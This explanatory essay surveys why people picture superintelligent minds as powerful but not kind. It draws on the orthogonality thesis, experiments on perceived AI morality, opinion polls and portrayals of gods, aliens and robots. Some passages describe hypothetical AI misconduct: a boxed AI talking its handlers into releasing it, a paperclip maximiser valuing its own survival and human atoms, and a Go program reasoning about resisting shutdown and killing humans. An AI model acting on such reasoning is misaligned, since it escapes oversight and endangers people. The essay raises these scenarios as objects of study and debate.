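# Why people imagine superintelligent beings with superhuman power but not superhuman benevolence

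## What would it mean for a mind to be superhuman in power but not in goodness?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Writers on the subject mostly mean artificial intelligence, but a god or a very advanced alien would also fit the definition. People usually imagine such a mind as powerful. It outplans its opponents, invents weapons nobody else understands and talks its way past its guards. They seem much less ready to imagine it as equally kind. This is puzzling, because we would expect a mind that is better than ours at nearly everything to be better at caring about others too.

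Some people, such as the Cambridge philosophers Price and Vold, want future machines to be "ethically as well as cognitively superhuman". The public expresses some doubt that this will happen, at least when researchers ask directly. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), 286 participants rated how likely a computer was ever to surpass a human in moral intelligence, and their average rating was 2.62, slightly below the scale's midpoint of 3. Other experiments suggest the opposite, so we can't assume that everyone imagines superintelligent beings as superhuman in power but not in goodness.

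### The basic terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's early paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at nearly everything, and its examples include social skills, wisdom and creativity in science. His *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* uses nearly the same wording and excludes both the chess computer Deep Blue, because it is good at only one thing, and the scientific community, because it is not integrated enough to count as one intellect. Including wisdom is a little awkward for anyone who wants to define cleverness without goodness, since in ordinary English a wise person knows what is worth wanting.

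Power is the ability to bring about outcomes, including ones that others try to prevent. Someone can be very intelligent and have little of it, like a genius in a locked cell. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence would probably still have a great deal of power, because it would plan better than anyone and could develop technologies that nobody else had. Even one on an isolated computer, able to communicate only by text, might persuade its handlers to let it out. This is why discussions of very intelligent minds so quickly turn to how powerful they would be.

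What a mind does with its power depends on its goals. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps achieve another goal. A student who works nights to pay for medical school wants the wages instrumentally, and she would probably quit the job if she were offered a free place. The standard example in this literature is a machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would also want metal, electricity and its own continued operation, but only because they help it make paperclips.

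Benevolence means caring about the welfare of others for its own sake, and acting on that care. This definition excludes much decent behaviour. *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (Cannon, 2010) summarises a talk by the researcher Joshua Fox that separated "instrumental" from "axiomatic" benevolence. Instrumental benevolence comes from other people's capacity to monitor, punish and reward, as when a shopkeeper gives correct change because the customers count it. Fox worried that humans may have no such capacity over a superintelligence. Only axiomatic benevolence fits the definition used here, and only that kind would outlast a large shift in power.

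The remaining term is anthropomorphism. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon et al., 2026) uses it for any attribution of human-like properties to non-human things, whether or not the evidence supports it. As an accusation, which is the sense that matters in this debate, it means more narrowly attributing human traits to something non-human without evidence that it has them. People do this with abilities, as when they say a slow vending machine is "thinking", and with motives, as when they say a car "didn't want" to start. Motives matter more here. Someone who expects a machine to crave conquest may be projecting human nature onto it, and so may someone who expects it to feel sympathy.

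### Two senses of "intelligence"

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle described cleverness as the ability to achieve whatever goal we have set ourselves. He thought it deserved praise if the goal was noble but was "mere smartness" if the goal was bad. He held that practical wisdom requires cleverness but is not the same thing.

Modern writers have kept both ideas and often call both "intelligence". In the narrow sense, intelligence is skill at reaching whatever goals one has. Bostrom (2012) uses this sense in *The Superintelligent Will*, where intelligence means something like skill at prediction, planning and the choice of means. In the wide sense, intelligence also includes the capacity to examine one's goals and judge whether they are worth having. Much of the dispute over superintelligence and goodness depends on which sense a writer means. A brilliant mind with terrible goals is easy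 to conceive if intelligence is only skill at reaching goals, but it begins to sound like a contradiction if intelligence includes judging goals well.

An example that Bostrom borrows from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows how widely a mind's power and goodness can differ. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he doesn't care about any pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but observes that the man could still be superb at planning. For example, he might efficiently schedule all his dental work for Tuesdays.

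In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) call the narrow sense of intelligence "instrumental" and the wide sense "general", and they accuse those who warn about superintelligence of switching between the two. They imagine a Go-playing program that is superhumanly good at achieving its goal. In the usual frightening story, this program can work out that it might win by bribing its opponent, that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can work out all this apparently cannot work out that some things are more important than winning at Go.

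They illustrate the difference with an army. A foot soldier finds good ways to carry out an order, while the general has to keep asking what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. But the general never questions whether to win the war, so she revises only an instrumental goal. Their chess example is stronger. An adult playing against a small child decides that crushing the child is not the point, and lets the child win. Even here, one could say that the adult's final goal was always a pleasant afternoon, not winning.

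In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) finds it hard to name any part of intelligence that would not serve some goal, and proposes to treat all intelligence as instrumental until someone produces a clear counterexample. On his account, a superintelligence could reflect on its final goals but would rarely have a reason to change them. The disagreement depends on whether there is any standard for judging a final goal other than the goals one already has. If there is, the wide sense of intelligence names a real ability that a mind could have more or less of. Otherwise, the wide sense is the same as the narrow one.

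The definition of intelligence can greatly change how plausible absurd goals seem in a superintelligence. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, identifies three meanings of the word in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. If intelligence means skill at prediction and planning, the essay rates absurd goals such as making endless paperclips "likely". If it means the ability to do essentially everything human minds do, including ponder moral dilemmas and interpret poetry, the essay rates such goals "highly unlikely". These ratings are one writer's judgement, without data, and a commenter fairly replied that many people in history have had a deep grasp of literature, a talent for moral philosophy and appalling desires.

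### Knowing what is right and wanting to do it

A mind can understand people and morality well without being moved to act well. Suppose a confidence trickster courts a lonely widow for her savings. He knows what she hopes for, which lies she will believe and which she will catch. He may understand her better than her own children do. He can predict how she will feel when she finds the account empty, and he could explain why such conduct is wrong better than most jurors could. His understanding helps him deceive her without making him any less willing to do it.

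The trickster has moral competence, the ability to know, predict and explain what is right or wrong, but he lacks moral motivation, the desire to do what is right. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, the psychologists Myers and Everett measure people's beliefs about the two separately. For competence, they ask how much an agent knows about moral norms, how well it can foresee good and bad outcomes, and how well it can justify its actions. For motivation, they ask how much it cares about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair. The trickster would score near the top on competence and near the bottom on motivation. Myers and Everett give psychopaths as a real example, since research suggests that some of them are highly intelligent and understand moral norms quite well but don't feel moved to follow them. *Safetywashing* (2024), a paper on tests of AI safety, mentions a related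 distinction between cognitive and compassionate empathy.

The same gap could exist in a mind far more capable than a human's. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, allows that a superintelligence might be better than anyone at saying what one ought to do and at writing ethics papers, yet not care what it ought to do. Bostrom similarly wrote early on that a superintelligence could do ethics better than human thinkers, insofar as ethics is a matter of reasoning and evidence, but that its designers would decide its original motivations.

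Some writers use "moral competence" more strictly. Freire and colleagues note that if the phrase implies motivation, responsibility and concern for others, then today's language models (AI systems that produce text) do not have it. They add that correct answers to moral questions may come from patterns in the training data, without any moral reasoning. So a system can sound wise and still fall short of competence even in the weaker sense. The trickster shows that a human being can understand a great deal about morality and still not care, but not that someone with complete understanding could fail to care. Some philosophers hold that anyone who really grasped the widow's loss, or sincerely judged the theft to be wrong, would feel at least some reluctance.

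### Malice and indifference

A mind that is not benevolent may be malicious or indifferent, though people who hear "not benevolent" tend to think of malice. A malicious mind has the suffering or destruction of others among its final goals, whereas an indifferent mind gives their welfare no weight in either direction. For example, a trickster who cheats a widow is indifferent to her if he would be just as content to take the money from a bank. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, made this distinction from the start, asking in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* whether a machine's actions will be "benevolent or malevolent, safe or uncaring".

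A powerful mind can do enormous harm through indifference alone, as a builder who drains a marsh kills the frogs without wishing them harm. *But why would the AI kill us?* discusses Yudkowsky's line that the AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you", but can use your atoms for something else, and adds that the living world also contains a lot of energy. In an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, reproduced in Caplan (2016), Yudkowsky argued that leaving you alive has an opportunity cost for a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Caplan agreed at least that AIs are not "automatically nice".

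The difference between malice and indifference still matters in practice. A malicious mind will go out of its way to hurt people who have nothing it needs. An indifferent one harms people when they are in its way or made of something useful, and otherwise leaves them alone. It will also treat them well for as long as that serves its goals, which may look exactly like benevolence.

A mind can also be benevolent without being superhumanly so. One risk Bostrom raises is that a superintelligence's makers build it to serve only themselves; it might care sincerely about a dozen people and not at all about the rest. Another possibility is a mind with superhuman power and the ordinary decency of a good neighbour. It would be far less alarming than the paperclip machine, though perhaps not safe.

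### What people imagine, what is possible and what is likely

The puzzle about power and goodness involves three questions, and people often answer one with evidence that is relevant only to another. The first question is what people imagine. We can answer it with surveys, experiments and the history of storytelling, but a film about a murderous computer provides evidence about its makers and audience and almost none about computers.

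Whether a mind could have vast power and no goodness is a philosophical question. One answer is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Pearce (2019), in *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, sees "nothing obviously incoherent" in a malevolent God or a callously indifferent superintelligence, at least before further reflection. Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, argues that a truly autonomous machine is necessarily ethical, using "autonomous" in a sense taken from moral philosophy. A cunning and destructive machine would not count as autonomous in this sense, but it would be just as destructive.

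Something can be possible and still be unlikely. A person could become fluent in Portuguese without ever picking up a swear word, but the way people learn languages makes that improbable. Superhuman power without goodness might be similarly possible but unlikely. Dung discusses a suggestion from the philosopher Peter Railton that learning to respond to moral features of the world and learning to respond to its other features depend on each other. If so, Dung writes, a superintelligence would "very likely, although not necessarily" have morally appropriate goals. Myers and Everett likewise point out that the orthogonality thesis is compatible with intelligence and good conduct going together in practice. The difference between possible and likely can also count against optimists. Bostrom notes that, under the thesis, a superintelligence with goals that respect human beings is possible but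 not necessarily easy to build.

Equally powerful minds could have very different odds of caring about anyone, depending on where they came from. Bostrom suggests that a mind copied from a human brain might inherit human motives, though the copying could corrupt them. He also suggests that an intelligent alien from a social species might well feel loyalty to its group and resent freeloaders, because evolution tends to produce such motives. An artificial mind need not care about any of these things unless the way it was made caused it to.

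## Do people expect a more intelligent machine to be a better one?

In nine experiments, Myers and Everett found that people who read about a more intelligent machine expected it to be more moral as well. We would not expect this if people pictured a superintelligence as powerful but not kind. However, participants did not reliably expect the more intelligent machine to be safer.

The researchers report 3,895 participants in total, although their nine sample sizes add up to 3,913. They pre-registered every experiment, recording their plans before collecting the data, so they could not try several analyses and report the most favorable one.

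Four of the nine studies were pilots. In one, people read an expert account that was either optimistic or pessimistic about how intelligent AI would become. Those who read the optimistic account rated future AI as more moral, more trustworthy and more dangerous. Another described an AI that was either good or bad at vaccine research. Its result is harder to interpret, because a machine that helps make vaccines sounds kind as well as clever. The later experiments avoided this problem by describing intelligence in general terms.

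### OmegaAI and Tom

In the five main experiments, participants read about either a machine called OmegaAI or a man called Tom. Each of the 695 people in Study 1a read only one description, so the study compared the answers of different people (a between-subjects design). For example, some read that experts had given OmegaAI a wide range of tests and found its intelligence "extremely high", while others read that experts had found it "very low". Other participants read the same kind of report about morality. Everyone then rated how intelligent, moral, trustworthy and dangerous the agent was, from 1 to 7.

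In Study 1b, 739 people rated an agent before and after it became far more intelligent. Tom starts out with very low intelligence, takes a newly invented pill and soon becomes "intelligent at a super-human level". OmegaAI makes the same leap thanks to a breakthrough in machine learning. Participants could probably guess what interested the researchers, but the design has the advantage of changing only one thing about the agent.

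In Study 1a, people rated the highly intelligent agents as more moral, with a partial eta squared of 0.12. This means that intelligence accounted for 12% of the variation in ratings that remained after setting aside what the experiment's other factors explained. By a common rule of thumb, 0.06 is a medium effect and 0.14 is a large one. In Study 1b, perceived morality also rose after the leap in intelligence, and it rose 0.89 points more for OmegaAI than for Tom.

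People also judged a highly moral agent to be more intelligent, and an immoral Tom to be especially dim. In Study 1b, making an agent more moral raised its perceived intelligence more than making it more intelligent raised its perceived morality. Myers and Everett take this asymmetry as a sign that a simple halo effect, in which one good trait improves our opinion of all the others, cannot fully explain their results.

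### Cleverer about morality, or more caring?

Study 1's definitions weaken these results. Its broad definition of intelligence included understanding the world, and its definition of morality included "knowing to do the right thing". Someone who understands the world well will usually know what hurts people, so participants may have meant only that a smarter OmegaAI would have more moral competence, which even the confidence trickster has.

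Myers and Everett dealt with this in Studies 2a, 2b and 3. They told participants to think of intelligence only as the agent's ability to achieve "whatever goal" it was working towards, which is close to Bostrom's narrow sense of the word. They also replaced the single question about morality with six, three on competence and three on motivation.

In Study 2a, 353 participants rated the more intelligent agents far higher on moral competence (partial eta squared 0.50). This is unsurprising, since an agent that is good at reaching its goals must be good at predicting the effects of its actions. But participants also rated these agents higher on moral motivation (0.16). Although they knew nothing about OmegaAI's goals, which could have been to make paperclips, they expected the more capable machine to care more about acting well.

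Study 2b repeated this with 362 people and the before-and-after design. Perceived moral competence rose by about the same amount for OmegaAI, the machine, and Tom, the man. Perceived moral motivation rose more for OmegaAI (effect size d = 1.07) than for Tom (d = 0.56). Here d is the average change divided by the typical spread of people's changes around that average. If the changes followed a bell curve, these values would mean that about 86 in 100 people gave OmegaAI a higher motivation score after the leap, and about 71 in 100 did so for Tom. Trust in OmegaAI rose about as much as its perceived moral motivation (d = 1.05), while trust in Tom barely changed (d = 0.12).

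It is odd that intelligence raised people's opinion of the machine more than their opinion of the man. Humans live by cooperating, so we have some reason to link intelligence with decency in a person, but much less reason to do so in a machine. Myers and Everett suggest that people see human morality as natural and intuitive, whereas a machine would have to work it out by reasoning. A simpler explanation is that people thought so little of the unintelligent OmegaAI that their opinion of it had more room to rise.

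Study 3 gives the more mundane explanation some support. Its 365 participants used a slider to show how much the leap in intelligence would itself change each trait, from "drastically reduced" to "drastically increased", instead of rating the agent twice. On this measure, the difference between OmegaAI and the human, Tom, disappeared. People expected moral motivation to increase for both OmegaAI (d = 0.92) and Tom (d = 0.89). They also expected OmegaAI to become more trustworthy (0.78) and more dangerous (0.46).

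### Kinder and more dangerous

The findings on danger vary a great deal from one experiment to the next.

| Experiment | What participants read about the AI | Perceived danger when the AI was smarter |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot A | Optimistic or pessimistic accounts of AI's future | Higher |
| Pilot B | An AI that was good or bad at vaccine research | Lower |
| Pilot C | A language model that suddenly became more intelligent | Higher |
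| Pilot D | An autonomous agent that suddenly became more intelligent | Higher |
| Study 1a | OmegaAI with very low or extremely high intelligence | No clear difference |
| Study 1b | OmegaAI before and after a breakthrough | Not lower |
| Study 2a | As in 1a, with intelligence as mere goal achievement | No clear difference |
| Study 2b | As in 1b, with intelligence as mere goal achievement | Slightly lower |
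| Study 3 | As in 2b, but participants rated the change directly | Higher |

The fall in Study 2b is very weak evidence, because the data fit "no change" about as well as they fit a fall. In the same study, people thought Tom became more dangerous after taking his pill.

Myers and Everett think that two expectations have opposite effects. People expect a more intelligent machine to be able to do more damage, which makes it seem more dangerous, but they also expect it to have better intentions, which makes it seem less so. Which effect is stronger may depend on details of the story. Study 3 offers some support for this, because participants who expected the largest gains in moral motivation tended to see less danger, while expected gains in moral competence made no clear difference. It is reasonable to hold both expectations, since greater power can make someone more dangerous even as their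 intentions improve, as when a conscientious teenager moves from a bicycle to a car.

Many participants in Study 3 probably expected both more moral motivation and more danger, rather than splitting into one group that expected a saint and another that expected a monster. If the answers followed a bell curve, the effect sizes imply that about 82 in 100 people who read about OmegaAI expected more moral motivation and about 68 in 100 expected more danger, so at least half must have expected both. This is a rough estimate, not a count of the actual answers, but the overlap is too large to come from a few confused people.

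### How far the experiments reach

All the main studies used British adults recruited through the website Prolific, and people elsewhere may think differently. Participants read short stories about an imaginary machine and reported what they expected of it, but they never had to rely on it. Every main study measured trust with a single question and danger with another, and Studies 1a and 1b also used a single question for morality. One question is a noisy way to measure a complicated attitude.

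It's also possible that participants trusted OmegaAI's makers rather than the machine itself. They may have assumed that any company able to build such a machine would also take care to make it behave well. Myers and Everett find this harder to reconcile with their before-and-after stories, which mention only a breakthrough in intelligence. It also doesn't explain why people thought better of Tom, who has no makers.

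A more serious limit is that the main studies compare an extremely capable mind with a very poor one. A machine of "very low" intelligence may seem unable to care about fairness, or about anything, so part of the rise in perceived morality may come from OmegaAI seeming able to care at all. That can't explain the whole rise, because perceived morality also rose in Pilots C and D, which started from an AI comparable to current models. But the low starting point in the main studies makes it hard to tell how much more moral people expect a machine to become once it is already as intelligent as humans.

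People can also believe that intelligence makes a machine more moral and still doubt that it will ever be more moral than a human. In Study 2a, people on average gave Tom higher scores than OmegaAI for both moral competence and moral motivation. This helps to explain why participants in the modified Moral Turing Test study doubted, on average, that a computer would ever surpass a human in moral intelligence.

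Myers and Everett call the belief that intelligence brings goodness a "moral illusion". Their experiments show that people hold this belief, but not that it is false. Myers and Everett accept that today's more capable AI systems tend to agree better with human moral judgements, but credit this mostly to deliberate safety training. If they are right, people who expect smarter machines to be morally better are roughly correct for now, but mistaken in thinking that intelligence is the main cause.

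### Competent but not so warm

The OmegaAI experiments show that people's opinion of a machine's character improves as its intelligence increases. They don't show whether that opinion improves as much as their opinion of its abilities. Psychologists often describe first impressions in terms of warmth (whether someone seems to mean well) and competence (whether they seem able to carry out what they intend). McKee, Bai and Fiske (2023), in *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence*, studied how 3,300 people judged AI systems on both.

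In one of their nine studies, 154 people rated real systems on five-point scales and saw them as more competent than warm, by a fairly large margin (d = 0.72). Programs that play games against people had the widest gap, averaging 3.65 for competence and 2.66 for warmth. Virtual assistants such as Siri had a narrower one, at 3.68 and 3.11. When people described AI systems in their own words, they also wrote more about what the systems could do than about whether the systems meant well.

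McKee and colleagues also found that how warm a machine seems depends on whose interests it appears to serve, and that how competent it seems depends partly on whether it can act without waiting for a human. They tested both in a game for small amounts of money, which 1,040 people played with an AI partner. Each player received ten tokens and could give any number of them to the other, and every token given was worth five to the player who got it. The two players earn the most together if both give everything away, but each is tempted to keep their own tokens. The researchers trained some of the AI partners to give weight to the human's winnings and others to give them much less weight. Participants rated the generous kind 3.08 for warmth on average and the selfish kind 2.26. They rated an AI as more competent if it moved without prompting, and they gave more tokens to partners they found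 warm.

In the usual frightening story, a superintelligence acts entirely on its own and wants something that conflicts with what we want. These findings suggest that people would see such a machine as very competent and very cold. OmegaAI left a better impression, but its description gave no hint that its goals conflicted with anyone's. Whether people imagine a superintelligence as kind or cold may therefore depend less on how intelligent they think it is than on whether they assume its goals conflict with ours. None of these experiments tests this directly. A new one could give OmegaAI a specific goal that threatens human interests and then raise its intelligence.

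Most of the systems in these studies were older and narrower than today's chatbots. *Humans Perceive Warmth and Competence in Large Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that people rate language models as more competent than other humans but only about as warm. The machines no longer seem colder than people, but their advantage in ability doesn't extend to warmth. *The silicon service spectrum*, a study of chatbots, found that people saw moderately competent models as warmer than the most and least competent ones. This doesn't fit well with the idea that more intelligence always makes a machine seem nicer. The effect Myers and Everett found may level off or reverse among the most intelligent machines, though we can't learn much about a superintelligence by comparing existing chatbots.

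### What if the superhuman mind is a human's?

People may be less generous towards humans who become superhumanly clever. *Treatments approved, boosts eschewed* (Koverola, Kunnari and colleagues, 2022) reports six experiments using stories about brain implants that improve memory, general intelligence or emotional stability. People generally approved of implants that relieve an ailment or even raise someone to the best human level, but they were more opposed to implants that take someone beyond it.

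Myers and Everett describe this work as linking superhuman cognitive ability with perceived immorality and dehumanization, and note that their own results point the other way. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because Koverola and colleagues measured whether people approved of the implants, thought them fair and saw the implanted person as less human. People can object to an enhancement, such as doping in sport, without thinking that it makes the user cruel.

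Some conflict probably remains, since seeing a person as less than fully human is not a favorable view of their character. Myers and Everett suggest that brain implants offend people's sense of purity and naturalness in a way that an improved machine does not. The experiments on implants partly fit this, because people who are easily disgusted by sexual matters were more likely to condemn the implants. But Tom's pill is not natural either, and people still thought slightly better of his morals after he took it. Perhaps swallowing a pill seems less disturbing than getting a brain implant. People more familiar with science fiction approved of the implants more, which counts against any simple theory that the genre teaches its audience to fear superhuman minds.

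### Hopes and fears in the polls

Opinion polls show much more pessimism about AI than the OmegaAI experiments. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five recent surveys of randomly selected Americans. In every one, more people viewed AI negatively than positively. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and most of the rest chose a middle answer. When Pew first asked in 2021, the concerned outnumbered the excited by only about two to one.

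These questions are about AI in general, but people are no keener on superintelligence. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 registered voters by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette, which defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything. In the survey, 58% opposed companies building it, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2025), published by a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reports that most Americans expect someone to build superhuman AI, and nearly three-quarters want its development to be slow and heavily regulated. Two-thirds think advanced AI is likely to cause "significant harm to humanity" if companies develop it without proper safeguards, which leaves open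 what people would expect with safeguards in place.

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38% of Americans surveyed were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. People can be concerned about something they think is improbable, such as a house fire, so these 73% don't necessarily expect extinction.

None of these pollsters asked whether a superintelligence would be benevolent, and we can't infer the answer from how much people fear AI. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more worried about autonomous AI agents doing so. Someone who fears what a dictator might do with a superintelligence is worried about the dictator's motives, and the machine may not need bad motives of its own. Similarly, 74% had little or no trust in the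 leaders of AI companies, which may explain some of the opposition to what those companies are building.

Still, many people do fear the machine itself. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a September 2026 poll in which most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, though many were optimistic about the scientific advances AI may bring. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports another poll in which eight in ten wanted AI kept under human control. People who were sure that a superintelligence would be benevolent would have less reason to want this. But wanting control doesn't show that people expect it to be callous, since most of us would want some control over an enormously powerful stranger even if we thought she was probably nice.

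The polls are American and the OmegaAI experiments are British, so we can't assume that their results describe the same people. But the results don't contradict each other. The experiments tested whether people expect a machine's character to improve with its intelligence, while the polls mostly measured whether people think AI is dangerous, and in Study 3 many people seem to have believed both. So the public only partly shares the picture of a mind with superhuman power but not superhuman benevolence. Many people fear the power and doubt that a machine's goodness would ever exceed our own, but they seem to expect its goodness to grow with its intelligence.

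## How have people imagined gods, aliens and thinking machines?

For most of history, the superhuman minds people imagined were gods. Aliens and thinking machines became popular much later. The gods, at least, are not generally imagined as callous, which we would not expect if people found it hard to imagine any superhuman mind as good.

### From Zeus to an all-good God

The gods of Greek myth have enormous power and ordinary human vices. In the *Iliad*, they take sides in the Trojan War and hold grudges. Hera seduces her husband Zeus so that he will fall asleep and stop interfering in the battle.

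Xenophanes, a Greek poet and philosopher of the sixth century BC, complained that the poets showed the gods stealing, committing adultery and deceiving one another. He thought people made gods in their own image. *The faces of God in America*, a study of how people picture God, quotes his remark that if horses and cattle could draw, each would draw gods that looked like themselves.

Later Jews, Christians and Muslims described God as perfectly good as well as all-powerful, and some theologians argued that a being who knew everything would have to be good. The scriptures of all three religions tell of floods and plagues sent by God, and believers still argue about how to reconcile these with perfect goodness. But many believers say that God cares about every person who has ever lived, which no human could do. This is a very clear example of superhuman benevolence, and billions of people have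 professed to believe in such a God.

Researchers disagree about when people began to believe in "moralising" gods, who care how humans treat each other. In *Big Gods* (2013), the psychologist Ara Norenzayan argued that such gods came early enough to help small groups grow into large societies, because people who think a god is watching will treat strangers more honestly. Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues tested this idea against historical records of 414 societies and reported in 2019 that moralising gods usually appeared after societies had become large and complex. Critics led by Bret Beheim then found that the analysis had treated missing evidence of moralising gods as evidence that there were none. This is a serious problem because small early societies without writing left few records of their beliefs. Whitehouse's team retracted the paper in 2021, but still concluded from a corrected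 analysis that complex societies came first.

Small societies can have moralising spirits too. Manvir Singh and colleagues studied the Mentawai people of Indonesia, who believe that a water spirit punishes those who fail to share meat. Such a spirit enforces a moral rule but isn't necessarily kind. So even if we knew when moralising gods first appeared, we still wouldn't know when people first imagined a god who loved them.

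### What believers say and what they picture

People find it easier to say they believe in an unlimited being than to keep one in mind. In *Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity*, Barrett and Keil (1996) asked 18 university students, some religious and some not, what God would be like if God existed. Seventeen agreed with each of three statements: God can read minds, God knows everything, and God can do several mental tasks at once.

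The same students listened to short stories about God and then judged whether various statements had appeared in them. In one story, a boy gets his leg caught between rocks in a river and prays for help. God is answering another prayer at the time, but "before long" pushes a rock aside and frees the boy. The story doesn't mention God finishing the other prayer first, and a God who can do many things at once wouldn't need to. The students wrongly remembered statements like this, which gave God human limits, as part of the stories 61% of the time, though they were right about 86% of the plain facts.

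The wording may have misled them, since "before long" suggests that the boy had to wait his turn. To check, Barrett and Keil gave 15 other students nearly the same stories, with God replaced by Uncomp, an imaginary supercomputer in the year 4093. The United Nations has covered the Earth with its sensors to "help keep peace and do good in the world". These students did somewhat better, getting 49% of the equivalent questions right, still far below their 82% on the plain facts. Some of them remembered Uncomp moving from place to place, although its description ruled this out and they had just passed a quiz on that description.

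In a further experiment, students kept the stories in front of them while they answered. Those who read about God did not do significantly better than those who read about Superman, even when they were instructed to think of God as radically different from a human. Students did much better with three invented beings called Mog, Beebo and Swek, whose powers they could look up on a written list. So people can think about an unlimited being without giving it human limits, but they seem to need time and reminders. When 13 people retold some of the stories in their own words, 12 of them added human limits that nobody had suggested. One wrote that God couldn't hear two birds singing because a jet was too loud.

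Heiphetz and Lane (2016) reviewed later research and found a similar gap. Adults clearly distinguish God's mind from human minds when asked directly, but much less clearly in their implicit responses.

Barrett and Keil's experiments were about God's attention, senses and location, so they don't show whether people also imagine limits to God's goodness. Uncomp had a program for ethics, but no question tested whether students forgot about it.

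Research on what people think God believes comes closer to the question of character. Epley, Converse, Delbosc and colleagues (2009) carried out seven studies for *Believers' estimates of God's beliefs are more egocentric than estimates of other people's beliefs*. In the first four, people gave their own views on social and ethical issues, then estimated the views of God and of other people. These others included Bill Gates, George W. Bush and an average American, according to the University of Chicago's summary of the research. People's own views matched their estimates of God's views more closely than their estimates of anyone else's.

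This might mean that believers take their opinions from God. To test this, the researchers changed people's opinions in two further studies. In one, people gave a speech for or against the death penalty in front of a camera, which tends to shift the speaker's own view. People's estimates of God's view shifted along with their own. In the last study, brain scans showed that thinking about God's beliefs engaged many of the same regions as thinking about one's own.

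Epley and colleagues call this egocentric, but consistency may explain part of it. Someone who thinks the death penalty is wrong, and that God is never mistaken, has to conclude that God thinks it is wrong too. They don't have to conclude the same about Bill Gates, because they can believe he is mistaken. Even so, the result suggests that when believers picture a perfectly good mind, they supply many of its values themselves.

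### Aliens with legs

People also borrow from what they know when they invent creatures that no scripture describes. In 1994, the psychologist Thomas Ward asked people to make up animals from a distant planet. Their creatures tended to have eyes, legs and matching left and right sides, like animals on Earth, even when he asked them to use their wildest imagination. Birdsell later gave people a similar task and reported in *Creative Cognition* that they too relied on familiar animals.

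Ward's explanation was that people think of a familiar example and alter it because that is easiest. In a later experiment, 45 of 71 students named particular Earth animals that had influenced their creature. Including one feature can also lead people to add others associated with it. When people had to invent an alien with feathers, those who started by thinking of birds were more likely to give it other bird-like features. Intelligence seems to have a similar effect, since students told to invent an intelligent alien gave it a more human form than students who weren't told to make it intelligent.

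If we invent minds the way we invent bodies, we probably give intelligent aliens human motives as well as human shapes. Someone imagining an overwhelmingly powerful alien may start from the powerful humans who come to mind most easily, many of whom are kings and conquerors. But Ward studied anatomy rather than motives, so this is a guess. A person could just as well start from a loving parent, who also seems overwhelmingly powerful to a small child.

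Science fiction offers some support for the guess. In Quillette's *Irrational AI-nxiety*, a psychologist notes that hostile aliens in fiction travel vast distances to enslave people and plunder the Earth, and argues that conquest is a human obsession that other intelligent species need not share. Some fictional aliens are friendly, but few are both very powerful and very kind. The alien in *E.T.* is gentle but needs children to protect him. Klaatu, the visitor in *The Day the Earth Stood Still* (1951), warns humanity against violence but backs up his warning with a threat to destroy the planet.

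### Machines that serve and machines that rebel

The first imaginary machines were neither especially wicked nor especially good. The Royal Society's report *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* traces them back to the *Iliad*, where the god Hephaestus has intelligent golden attendants who help him in his forge. In another legend he has a bronze giant, Talos, who throws stones at pirates. The robots in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", destroy their human masters.

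Similar fears appeared in newspapers when engineers built the first electronic computers. A blog post from Oxford University Press (2018) quotes predictions from the 1940s that humans would end up as button-pushers serving an "aristocracy of super-minds". One newspaper called an early computer designed by Alan Turing nearly as frightening as the atom bomb.

In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Cave and Dihal (2019) reviewed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and identified four hopes, each with a matching fear. In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal then surveyed 1,078 members of the British public about all eight. The table gives the share who thought each one likely to come true, defined as a score of at least 8 out of 10.

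| Hope | Likely | Matching fear | Likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality: AI medicine lets us live forever | 19% | Inhumanity: we become more machine than human | 12% |
| Ease: computers do more of our tasks | 48% | Obsolescence: machines replace the need for humans | 35% |
| Gratification: AI becomes the perfect friend | 18% | Alienation: we prefer AI to other people | 18% |
| Dominance: AI gives our military smarter weapons | 42% | Uprising: computers become more powerful than us | 30% |

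None of the four hopes is that the machine will be good. The perfect friend comes closest, but Cave and Dihal describe it as "ready to meet our every desire", which sounds more like a devoted servant. A friend who cared about your welfare would sometimes refuse you what you wanted. Cave and Dihal chose these categories themselves, and the categories don't show how many of the 300 works contain a benevolent machine. But they suggest that people's hopes for AI are mostly about what it could do for them and much less about whether it would care.

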